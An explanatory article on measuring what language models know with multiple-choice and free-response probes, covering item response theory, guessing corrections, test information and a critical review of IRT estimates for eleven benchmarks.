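# Designing knowledge probes for language models with item response theory and distractor analysis

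## How a test question measures knowledge

A knowledge probe is a set of questions that researchers use to find out what a language model knows. Most probes use the multiple-choice format of school and licensing exams, and much of the theory for interpreting the answers comes from psychometrics, the statistical study of how to measure abilities and other mental attributes. Whether the test-taker is a person or a model, the tester sees only answers and has to infer from them something that nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses the psychologists' term "construct" for such a quantity, and points out that each question has its own errors, for instance from a confusing phrase, which can average out over many questions. How much a question helps depends on its difficulty, how sharply it separates strong test-takers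 from weak ones, and how easily a test-taker can guess the answer. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that quantify these properties and give the probability of a correct answer as a function of them and the test-taker's ability.

### Items, and two ways of reading a model's answer

An item is one test question and its scoring rule. In a multiple-choice item, the stem is the question text, the key is the correct option, and the distractors are the incorrect options. For example, one item in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, has a stem about the form in which silicon most commonly occurs in nature. The key is "oxide", and the distractors are "metallic element", "sulfide" and "fluoride".

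A person marks a choice on paper, but with a language model the tester has to decide what counts as the choice. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character). One common method ends the prompt with "Answer:" and treats whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest next-token probability as the model's choice. This takes a single step of computation and always yields an answer, as Kearns notes of the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that scored several thousand open models this way.

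In the other method, the model writes its answer, and a fixed rule or a second model extracts the choice from the text. This is the only option for many commercial models, because their developers do not give access to the probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher mathematics, therefore used generated text for closed models. For open models, it used a variant of the probability method that compares the probabilities of the full option texts, averaged per token so that long options are not at a disadvantage. A ranking that includes both groups compares scores obtained by two different methods.

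The two readings can differ widely. A model trained to follow instructions may begin its reply with "Sure" or "The", and the letter probabilities at that point may not match the answer it goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token choices were a very poor guide to the text answers of such models. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the size of the gap on MMLU depended on the model. Of two small models from early in the decade, Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored 53.2% by first token and 53.6% by text, while Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% by first token, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and 50.8% by text.

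Even with the letter method, scores can depend on small details of tokenization. *Mind the Gap* (2025) varied whether the space after "Answer:" belonged to the prompt or to the same token as the letter. Across 15 models and six datasets, this changed accuracy by up to 11%. It also changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led with 82.31% when the space belonged to the prompt, and Qwen 2.5 72B led with 83.24% when it belonged to the letter's token. When models answer in text, the probe's designer must also decide whether to ask for reasoning first. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found that asking for reasoning raised GPT-4.1 mini from 81.84% to 89.12% on a sample of MMLU, but added less than one point for Qwen2.5-7B. Some MMLU questions need calculation, and reasoning can also help a model work out an answer it could not give immediately. A score with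 reasoning therefore measures something somewhat different from a score without it, and the designer needs to choose which to measure before comparing models.

### Recognizing an answer and recalling it

A test-taker has to recognize the answer among the options on a multiple-choice item, but has to produce it on a free-response item, which has a stem and no options. People often recognize answers they cannot recall, and language models show the same gap, which is sometimes extreme.

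Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. They scored recall by dividing the number of names that appeared in both the true and generated lists by the number of distinct names across the two. For papers with at most two citations, the average score was 0.009, where 1 is a perfect match. They then offered GPT-4o four author lists of equal length, the true one and three with random names from the same field. For the same little-cited papers, it picked the true list about 84% of the time.

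*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with ordinary vocabulary. The researchers gave six open models a definition and asked for the word, 21 times per item. In English, the models failed every attempt on 15 to 29% of the items. The researchers then showed each missed word among four options, in four different orders, and counted it as recognized if the model chose it at least three times. A model guessing at random would pass this test about one time in twenty. Among the failures with a clear result, recognized words outnumbered unrecognized ones by 11.2 to 1.

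Such results partly support the conclusion that the models hold far more knowledge than they can express. When Xia and colleagues supplied the first letter of a word that a model had failed to produce in all 21 attempts, the model produced it 50 percentage points more often than in a further attempt without the letter. But a model can also choose correctly by inferring which option best fits the definition. To test how much this inference contributes, they replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one. The models chose the substitute in 27.6 to 41.2% of cases. With the right word restored, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the substitute. Xia and colleagues treat that difference as an upper limit on the part of recognition that depends on the particular word.

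How well a model recognizes a paper's author list depends partly on the distractors. In a harder version of the test, Zhong and colleagues made each wrong list by keeping the true first author and replacing one other name with a real collaborator of the first author. Accuracy on the least-cited papers fell from about 84% to about 65%, so models must have answered some of the earlier questions by noticing which names were plausible for the topic. The harder version may still be too easy. Each wrong list differs from the true list by one name, so for a paper with many authors, the true list tends to share the most names with the other three options, and a model could favor it for that reason alone.

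Recall and recognition can also change differently as a model is trained further. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) followed a model through further training on a specialist domain. The model's exact-match score on TriviaQA, a free-response trivia test, fell from 65.03 to 43.95, while its scores on MMLU and on the medical multiple-choice test MedMCQA held steady or rose slightly. Because the tests contain different questions, this is weaker evidence than an item-by-item comparison, but it shows that a tester who ran only the multiple-choice tests would have missed the loss.

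### Correcting a score for guessing

A test-taker who knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice items right. Let K be the share of items whose answer the test-taker knows, and c the chance of success on the remaining items. The accuracy A that the tester observes is then

A = K + (1 − K)c

and solving for K gives the correction for guessing:

K = (A − c)/(1 − c)

With four options and blind guessing, c is 0.25, so a model with an accuracy of 0.60 has K = (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47. Zhong and colleagues applied this correction. It converts GPT-4o's 84% accuracy on the least-cited papers to a K of 0.79, and the 65% on the harder version to 0.53.

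Examination boards often get the same result by deducting points. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* describes a version in which a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 1/(n − 1) of a point, where n is the number of options. On a four-option test, sixty right and forty wrong answers score 60 − 40/3 = 46.7 points out of 100, which is again 0.47.

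The correction for guessing depends on c, the probability of guessing an item correctly. Setting c to one divided by the number of options assumes that the guesser ignores the content of the options and gains nothing from their positions. If the correct answer is option C in 40% of the items, a model that always answers C scores 0.40. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) therefore sets the chance level at the accuracy of the best constant answer, so that a model that ignores its input cannot score above zero after correction. When items differ in their number of options, the correction has to be made item by item. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, does this by scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −c/(1 − c), which is −1/3 with four options and −1/9 with ten.

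A more serious problem is the cue, a feature of the options or wording that reveals the key to a test-taker who lacks the knowledge. The key may be the longest option, or the only one that fits the stem grammatically. Suppose cues allow a model without the relevant knowledge to reach an accuracy of 0.41. For the same observed accuracy of 0.60, the correction then gives K = 0.19/0.59 = 0.32, nearly a third less than the estimate with c = 0.25. A tester who assumes c = 0.25 without checking would overestimate the model's knowledge and have no way to notice.

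The formula also makes the strong assumption that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, reports that critics have attacked this assumption ever since a correction of this type appeared in 1920, because most examinees have partial knowledge. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* points out that a test-taker who can rule out two of the three distractors succeeds half the time. A model that did this on every item would have an accuracy of 0.50 and a K of 0.33, even though it knew no answer for certain. False beliefs lower K. A model that has learned a popular misconception will confidently choose the matching distractor, and if it does so often enough, its K is negative. K is best read as accuracy rescaled so that the chosen floor is 0 and a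 perfect score is 1. It measures the share of facts the model knows only to the extent that the know-or-guess assumption holds.

### What a total score leaves out

A and K are both averages over a whole test. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 items correctly. One gets the 60 easiest items right. The other misses 20 of those but gets 20 of the hardest items right. Their totals are equal, but the second pattern needs an explanation. The model may have a gap in one subject, it may have guessed well, or some items may have the wrong key.

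Classical test theory, the older psychometric theory, deals mainly with total scores. In its basic equation, X = T + E, the observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E. It also offers two simple statistics for single items. One is the share of test-takers who answer the item correctly, which *Retrieval practice and spaced learning*, a study of Dutch medical students, treats as part of standard item analysis. The other is the item–total correlation, which is high when the test-takers who get the item right also do well on the whole test. If this correlation is near zero or negative, the item may be faulty or may measure something else.

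Both statistics are easy to compute, but their values depend on who took the test. For example, 60% of small models but 95% of large models may answer the same item correctly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists further limits of the item–total correlation, including that its maximum shrinks as the share of correct answers moves away from one half. If total scores follow a bell curve, the maximum is about 0.8 for an item that half the test-takers get right and just under 0.6 for one that 90% get right. Deleting every item whose correlation is below a fixed cutoff will therefore remove too many very easy and very hard items.

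### Four logistic curves

IRT replaces the single share of correct answers with a curve. The horizontal axis is ability, written θ (theta), which IRT estimates from the pattern of a test-taker's answers. The vertical axis is the chance P of a correct answer. Ability has no natural unit, so it is scaled by convention to give the group of test-takers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The four usual curves add one property of the item at a time.

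The one-parameter model has only a difficulty, b:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 0.73 if their ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 0.88 if it is two units above. All items have curves of the same shape at different positions along the axis, so the estimate of ability depends only on how many items a test-taker got right. The pattern of answers is used only to check whether the model fits.

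The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises around b:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The curve is steepest at θ = b, where its slope is a/4. A low a makes the curve flat, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) interprets as meaning that even some highly able models failed the item. From this model onward, the ability estimate depends on which items a test-taker answered correctly, not only on how many. Suppose a test has four items with b = 0, two of them with a = 0.5 and two with a = 2. If two language models each answer two items correctly, the one that gets only the flat items right has an estimated ability of −0.86, and the one that gets only the steep items right has an estimated ability of +0.86.

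The three-parameter model raises the floor of the curve from 0 to a guessing parameter, c:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the know-or-guess equation again, P = F + (1 − F)c, if the two-parameter curve F(θ) is read as the chance that the test-taker knows the answer. The parameter c need not be one divided by the number of options. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, note that c is often lower in practice and call it a pseudo-chance level. A good distractor attracts test-takers who know a little and so keeps their success rate below that of blind guessing, while a cue raises it above.

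For an item with a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.25, a weak model at θ = −1 has an exponent −a(θ − b) of 2.25, so F is 1/(1 + 9.49), or 0.095. Its chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.095 = 0.32, mostly from guessing. At θ = 0.5, ability equals difficulty, so F is one half and the chance is 0.625, midway between the floor of 0.25 and the ceiling of 1. At θ = 2, the chance is 0.93.

The four-parameter model lowers the ceiling from 1 to an upper limit, d:

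P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A ceiling below 1 allows for items that even the strongest test-takers sometimes miss, for example because the stem is ambiguous or the key is wrong. Without it, a single miss can lower a strong model's ability estimate too much. In the three-parameter example, a model at θ = 3 has a 1.7% chance of a wrong answer, so an error is strong evidence against high ability. With d = 0.95, the chance is 6.6%, so the same error is weaker evidence.

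Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service helped to found item response theory in the 1950s. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960. The American statistician Allan Birnbaum worked out the two- and three-parameter logistic models, which appeared in 1968 in a textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick. In 1981, Lord and M. A. Barton studied the upper limit in a report that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites.

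### How much one answer reveals

An item that every model answers correctly does nothing to tell the models apart, and neither does one that every model fails. Fisher information expresses how much one item's answer narrows the estimate of ability, at a given level of ability:

I(θ) = [P′(θ)]² / (P(θ)[1 − P(θ)])

Here P′ is the slope of the curve. Information is high where the curve is steep, because a small difference in ability there makes a large difference to the probability of a correct answer. For the two-parameter model, the formula reduces to a²F(1 − F), which peaks at a²/4 when θ = b. Doubling the discrimination a makes the peak four times as high but only doubles the total area under the information curve, which equals a (*CalibratedRubric*, 2026). An item with high discrimination therefore gives a lot of information over a narrow range of ability and little information outside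 it.

Guessing reduces an item's information because some correct answers come from luck. Peh and colleagues derive the size of the loss in a paper about examinations in which people may use an AI assistant. Their floor, c, is the success rate of a candidate who merely copies the assistant's output, but the algebra is the same for multiple-choice guessing. The floor multiplies the item's information by 1 − c/P(θ), which equals (1 − c)/(1 + c) at θ = b. With four options and blind guessing, c is 0.25 and 60% of the information at θ = b remains. For an item with a = 1.5, that is a drop from 0.56 to 0.34. With ten options, c is 0.10 and the information is 0.46.

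The loss is much larger for models whose ability is below the item's difficulty. The table shows the information for the same item, with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, at three levels of ability.

| Guessing floor | θ = −1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Ten options (c = 0.10) | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Four options (c = 0.25) | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

At θ = −1, a four-option item provides less than a quarter of the information it would without guessing. Hard multiple-choice items are therefore a poor way to compare weak models, which all score close to the guessing rate whatever they know.

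The information of a whole test is the sum of the information from its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that sum. For 100 items like this one, the standard error at θ = 0.5 is 0.13 without guessing, 0.15 with ten options and 0.17 with four. Matching the precision of 100 items without guessing would take 122 ten-option items or 167 four-option items. Ten options give the full gain over four only if the model cannot easily rule out any of the nine distractors. If it can rule out six, it is choosing among four options and c is back at 0.25. This is one reason testers carry out distractor analysis, the study of which wrong options test-takers choose.

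### What the models assume

The curves above all use a single θ, which assumes that one ability accounts for a test-taker's results on every item. This is often doubtful for human examinees, but may be less so for language models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that all current models learn mainly by predicting internet text, and that this common objective may dominate their performance across subjects. *Zipbench* (2026) offers some support. It ranked the items in four benchmarks by difficulty and found the results of 20 models consistent with a single order on each benchmark. Success rates fell as difficulty rose, and stronger models solved nearly everything that weaker ones solved. Such averages can still hide exceptions, such as a model that is strong in biology and weak in law.

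A single ability may also fit the data well without being knowledge. Kearns reviews earlier studies that found one dominant factor behind many benchmark scores, and argues that this factor is largely a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a chemistry probe that ranks models in the same order as any other test gives little evidence about their knowledge of chemistry in particular.

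The models also assume local independence: once ability is fixed, success on one item gives no information about success on another. Paraphrases of one question violate this assumption, as do items that depend on the same passage or can be answered with the same trick. Asking a language model each item in a fresh session does not solve the problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that the dependence comes from something the items share, such as a fact they all require, and not from memory between items. This dependence makes the test seem more precise than it is. If 100 items are ten questions with ten paraphrases each, and a model always answers all ten versions alike, the test contains the information of ten items and its true standard error is about three times the one that the formula gives.

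Testers can check for this with Q3, a statistic developed by the psychometrician Wendy Yen. They subtract the predicted chance of success from each actual result, then correlate the remainders for every pair of items. A clearly positive correlation means the two items have something in common besides ability. The usual remedy is to treat a cluster of related items as a single unit.

Finally, an item's a and b values depend on the population of test-takers who supplied the data, partly because that population sets the scale. Suppose a tester refits the example item on a stronger and more uniform group of models, whose mean is 1 and standard deviation is 0.5 on the old scale. Rescaling this group to the standard mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 changes the item's difficulty from 0.5 to −1 and its discrimination from 1.5 to 0.75. Each model's predicted probability of answering correctly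 stays the same, and the tester can convert one scale into the other using items common to both tests.

The conversion works only if the items keep their relative difficulty in the new group, and it is hard to define that group for language models. Kearns doubts that language models form a "population" in the sense the statistics require. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, the set of available models changes quickly, and design choices such as size affect results in a way that has no parallel among human examinees. A difficulty estimated on the open models of 2024 may not hold for a model trained two years later on different data, so a tester who wants to reuse it has to check it against new answers.

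## Eleven benchmarks measured item by item, and whether the estimates can be trusted

A tester estimates an item's curve from the answers of the models that took the test, and has far fewer models than an examination board has students. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted the four-parameter curve to 41,871 items from 11 well-known benchmarks, using the answers of 12 models. They concluded that most of the benchmarks were too easy for the strongest models, that models had probably seen many of the items in training (contamination), and that some science questions were badly posed. Their averages for whole benchmarks are informative, but their estimates for single items are much less reliable because each depends on only 12 right-or-wrong answers.

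### Two networks that learn the parameters

PSN-IRT, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses two small neural networks. One takes a language model's identity and outputs its ability θ. The other takes an item's identity and outputs the item's discrimination a, difficulty b, guessing parameter c and upper limit d, which Zhou and colleagues call feasibility. Each identity is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position reserved for that model or item. The item network never receives the text of a question, so it can learn about an item only from which models answered it correctly.

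During training, the two networks produce their five numbers for one model and one item, and the four-parameter formula turns these into a probability P of a correct answer. The training loss compares P with the actual outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

If P is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the model answered correctly and 2.30 when it did not. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the average loss.

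Older estimators can fit the same curve without a neural network. Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a large sample of plausible values, and variational inference approximates that sample with a simpler distribution that is faster to compute. Zhou and colleagues trained each method on 60% of the outcomes, used 20% to decide when to stop training, and predicted the remaining 20%. PSN-IRT predicted 80.0% of these outcomes correctly, compared with 70.7 to 72.1% for four older estimators using the same four-parameter curve. Deep-IRT, an earlier neural method that builds on the one-parameter model, predicted 79.7% correctly.

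The extra item parameters explain little of this gain. In the appendix, Zhou and colleagues report that PSN-IRT reached 79.5% with difficulty as its only item parameter, while maximum likelihood with the same one-parameter curve reached 72.2%. This gap probably arises because maximum likelihood can produce extreme estimates when an item has few answers. An average item had about seven answers in the training data, and if all seven were correct, the best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity. Common precautions in neural training, such as early stopping and penalties on large weights, keep estimates away from such values.

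PSN-IRT did worse with two parameters (75.6%) than with one. The two-parameter curve can reproduce the one-parameter curve by setting every a to 1, so the drop must come from overfitting or an unlucky training run. If such effects can lower the result by four points, the half-point advantage of four parameters over one is weak evidence that the extra parameters describe anything real.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether each method ranks the models consistently. They split the test data in two, ranked the 12 models on each part, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. PSN-IRT scored 1.00 and maximum likelihood 0.97. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a single swapped pair lowers τ by 2/66, or 0.03, which is the difference between the two methods. Three of the older estimators also reached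 1.00 with a simpler curve. PSN-IRT fell to 0.88 with the three-parameter curve, which is equivalent to four swapped pairs.

### How the benchmarks compare

To analyze the benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues retrained PSN-IRT on all the outcomes. The table, ordered by information, gives their averages over each benchmark's items.

| Benchmark | Items | Answer format | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Guessing c | Upper limit d | Information |
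|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | Multiple choice | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.0014 |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 800 | Free | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0013 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 14,042 | Multiple choice | −0.84 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.0008 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 500 | Code | −0.35 | 1.36 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.0007 |
| BBH (assorted reasoning) | 6,511 | Mixed | −0.60 | 1.38 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.0006 |
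| Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3,000 | Free | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.0006 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 10,042 | Multiple choice | −1.04 | 1.29 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.0006 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 295 | Multiple choice | −1.16 | 1.28 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | Code | −0.64 | 1.45 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.0005 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 1,319 | Free | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |
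| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | Free | −0.24 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |

TheoremQA is the hardest set and ARC-C the easiest. MATH has the highest discrimination and GPQA Diamond the lowest. Zhou and colleagues ranked the benchmarks on each property and added up the ranks. Chinese SimpleQA came out best overall, despite ranking ninth of 11 on feasibility. No benchmark did well on every property.

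The guessing estimates mostly follow the answer format. MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-C lie between 0.24 and 0.26, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The three lowest values are for Chinese SimpleQA, MATH and TheoremQA, where a model has to produce a name, a number or an expression and has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

Guessing cannot fully explain the estimates of c. The estimate for HumanEval is 0.16, and no model writes a working program by luck one time in six. The weakest models in the sample could solve some easy programming and arithmetic tasks, so c partly reflects their ability on such benchmarks.

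### Why the flattest items can be the most informative

GPQA Diamond ranks highest on information and lowest on discrimination. This is possible because a highly discriminating item is informative only over a narrow range of ability.

An item with the average MATH parameters in the table provides 0.37 units of information at an ability equal to its difficulty, while an item with the average GPQA Diamond parameters provides 0.05 at its own difficulty. For a strong model at θ = 3, the MATH curve has almost reached its upper limit, so a small change in ability barely affects the chance of success, and the item provides only 0.0004 units. The GPQA curve is still rising slowly there and provides 0.0042, about twelve times as much. The GPQA item becomes more informative than the MATH item somewhere between θ = 1 and θ = 2.

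The ranking by information therefore depends on the ability level the tester chooses. Zhou and colleagues do not state theirs, but it must lie far above most items' difficulty, because their average information for MATH is about a nine-hundredth of the maximum an average MATH item can provide. At that level, GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA rank highest because their items are hard and have curves that rise slowly. The order would probably be different for a tester comparing weaker models.

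The average information per item also doesn't account for the length of the test. With 198 items at 0.0014 each, GPQA Diamond has a total information of 0.28 and a standard error of about 1.9, which is too large to separate strong models. MMLU has 14,042 items at 0.0008 each, for a total of about 11 and a standard error of 0.3. GPQA Diamond therefore gives more information per item about a strong model, but the full MMLU measures such a model more precisely. This assumes that MMLU's items are independent of each other, which is doubtful because so many of them come from the same subjects.

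Zhou and colleagues found a similar result in a selection experiment. They ranked the stronger models on various subsets of items and compared the rankings with public leaderboards where people vote on models' answers. With all 41,871 items, τ was 0.24. With the 1,000 most informative items, it was 0.90. These values are consistent with a ranking of seven models in which the full set ordered eight of the 21 pairs differently from the voters, and the selected items only one. When Zhou and colleagues instead selected the 1,000 most discriminating items, the variance of the strong models' scores was zero to four decimal places. Highly discriminating but fairly easy items separate weak models from strong ones but don't distinguish the strong ones from each other.

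The improvement is large, but the experiment ranked models whose answers had helped set the item parameters, so it does not test how well the selection would rank a new model. Agreement with voters is also a doubtful standard for a knowledge probe, because people vote on style as well as accuracy.

### Saturation, contamination and flawed questions

Zhou and colleagues use the item parameters to diagnose three problems. One is saturation, where models do so well on a test that it can no longer measure improvement. Item difficulties rarely exceed 1.0, while the estimated abilities of top models such as DeepSeek-V3 are well above 3.0. They also computed the slope of each item's curve at the ability of the best model, which they call local efficiency headroom. The average is 0.0038 for GSM8K, so one more unit of ability would raise the chance of success by at most about 0.4 percentage points.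 For TheoremQA, the hardest set, it is 0.0145, or about 1.5 points.

This is convincing for GSM8K and ARC-C, because their upper limits are above 0.9 and strong models get nearly everything right. The 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, and later models have even less room to improve on these sets. But calling TheoremQA saturated is misleading. Its slope is low because its fitted upper limit is 0.50, so the curve is flat where models still fail about half the time. By the formula, a model at θ = 3 has only a 47% chance of answering an average TheoremQA item correctly.

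Zhou and colleagues interpret a low upper limit as a flaw in the question. Their example is a Chinese-language chemistry item that asks what reaction occurs when a eutectic mixture reaches its eutectic temperature. Its estimated limit is 0.18, and they suggest that the wording may be ambiguous. But the four-parameter curve can explain strong models' failures on an item in two ways. The item may have a low upper limit (d), so that even the most able models will usually miss it, or a very high difficulty (b), so that no model in the sample is able enough to answer it. If every model fails, the two explanations fit equally well. The difference matters for a knowledge probe because the tester should delete a broken question but keep a sound one about an obscure fact that current models have not learned. To tell which it is, a person has to check the question and its key.

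The evidence for contamination is weaker still. Zhou and colleagues found many items with guessing estimates far above the usual level, and suggest that the models' training data may have included these questions or their answers. They give the example of a psychology question about what Wilder Penfield's studies of electrical brain stimulation imply about forgetting. Its guessing estimate (c) is 0.75, and its content is available online. In the discussion they call this a risk of contamination, but when they summarize their findings, they include contamination "in numerous items" without that qualification.

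Luck alone would produce many such items. The floor of a curve depends mainly on the weakest test-takers, and the sample includes four models added because they were relatively weak. If these four guess blindly and independently on a four-option question, there is a 5% chance that at least three of them are right. On a test as long as MMLU, that makes about 710 items that weak models appear to answer easily, even without contamination. Weak models may also know the answer. Many models will have learned facts that are widely available online, and a knowledge probe is supposed to credit them for that. Contamination matters when a model has memorized the particular question, and a high guessing estimate cannot distinguish that from ordinary knowledge.

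### What twelve answers can support

Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 2¹², or 4,096, different patterns, so many of the 41,871 items must share one. When two items have the same pattern, the answers provide no basis for estimating them differently, even if their content differs.

If the tester swaps the roles of model and item, Fisher information also shows how precisely a group of models can determine an item's curve. The table below gives approximate standard errors for an item with a = 1 and b = 0. These are optimistic because the calculation assumes a two-parameter curve with no guessing, normally distributed model abilities with a standard deviation of 1, and exact knowledge of those abilities.

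| Number of models | Standard error of difficulty b | Standard error of discrimination a |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With 12 models, difficulty estimates are uncertain by about 0.6 units, which is precise enough to tell a very easy item from a very hard one. Discrimination estimates are uncertain by three quarters of their value, so it is hard to tell a flat item (a = 0.5) from a steep one (a = 1.5). Estimating c and d as well makes the errors larger.

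The choice of models adds to the problem. Zhou and colleagues used eight strong models and four much weaker ones, with few in between. Including weaker models was sensible, because strong models alone would get most items right and provide little information about the items. But if all eight strong models pass an item and all four weak ones fail it, any curve that rises steeply somewhere in the gap between the two groups fits the data. The answers therefore can't determine where in the gap the item's difficulty lies or how steep the curve is.

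Zhou and colleagues tested the stability of their estimates by refitting PSN-IRT on random subsets containing 30%, 50% and 70% of the items. They consider the estimates stable because the new ones correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95 for difficulty and 0.74 to 0.82 for discrimination. But every refit used the same 12 models' answers to each item, so the check does not test how the estimates would change with 12 different models. Correlations as low as 0.74 are also a bad sign, because with the same answers for each item, most of the disagreement must come from the fitting procedure.

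Averages over a benchmark are more reliable than single estimates because independent errors partly cancel out. If the standard error of one item's discrimination is 0.76, the average over GPQA Diamond's 198 items has a standard error of about 0.05. The gap between the average discriminations of GPQA Diamond (0.86) and MATH (1.58) is far larger. The errors are not fully independent, since the same 12 models answered every item and one odd model can shift a whole benchmark. Still, the broad order of the benchmarks is believable. The flags on individual items are at most suggestions for what to check by hand.

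### Simulations where the truth is known

The true item parameters of a real benchmark are unknown, so researchers cannot check their estimates directly. They can instead test the estimator in a simulation, where they choose the true parameters, generate artificial answers from them, run the estimator on those answers and compare its estimates with the true values.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale. They simulated answers under three common IRT models in 18,000 conditions, using realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They then compared four estimators: MCMC, variational inference, a neural estimator of the same pseudo-Siamese type as PSN-IRT, and marginal maximum likelihood, a standard method in human testing that averages over an assumed distribution of abilities.

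No estimator suited every case. The classical methods could require too much computation to be feasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled to them could give unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Jiang and colleagues note that the abilities of language models may be skewed, clustered or multi-peaked. The sample in *Lost in Benchmarks?* has both weaknesses, as it has only 12 models, split into a strong group and a weak one.

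According to Bulut (2026) in *Model or Scaffold?*, Jiang and colleagues found that even 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. They recommend that testers check their own case by simulating data from their fitted model. A tester with 40 models, for example, would fit the curves, treat the estimates as true, and generate answers for 40 simulated models with the same spread of ability. The tester would then refit the curves to these answers and compare the new estimates with the originals. If the difficulties correlate at 0.9 with the originals and the discriminations at 0.3, the tester can use the difficulties but should ignore the discriminations.

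Bulut followed this advice in a study of coding agents, which combine a language model with a program that gives it tools and instructions. He simulated 160 leaderboards, each with roughly 27 or 54 agents attempting 200 or 500 tasks, and fitted a model in which tasks differ only in difficulty. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This is compatible with the warning about 30 test-takers, because Bulut estimated only one number per task. His simulated tasks also varied widely in difficulty, which makes them easier to rank.

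Item curves that differ only in difficulty may be enough to rank models. Bulut also analyzed 166 real submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Adding a discrimination parameter for each task improved the fit, but the resulting ability estimates correlated at 0.995 with those from difficulty alone. The extra parameters matter more for judging items, which requires testing more models.

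*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes fits to 12 models, the same number that Zhou and colleagues used, with each model removed in turn. The average correlation between the new difficulties and the original ones was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. This is somewhat reassuring about small samples because no single model controlled the result, but any two of these fits share at least ten models. Refitting on two separate groups of models would be a harder test, and more relevant to a tester who plans to reuse the difficulties on future models.

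### Whether an item's properties survive translation

Translating a question changes its wording but should not change the fact it asks about. If discrimination and guessing are properties of the underlying question, they should be similar in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* with about 100 open models of under 20 billion parameters each. The models answered 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. They fitted one-, two- and three-parameter curves separately for each language and checked whether the items came out in the same order across languages.

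Item difficulty carried over moderately well between languages. With the one-parameter curve, the rank correlation between two languages averaged about 0.50 for the mathematics problems and 0.52 for MMLU, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Related languages agreed more. On the mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.72 for German and Russian, compared with 0.19 for French and Telugu. Within MMLU, science and medicine were more consistent than the other subjects. Guessing parameters correlated at about 0.35 on both sets, and discriminations at only about 0.10.

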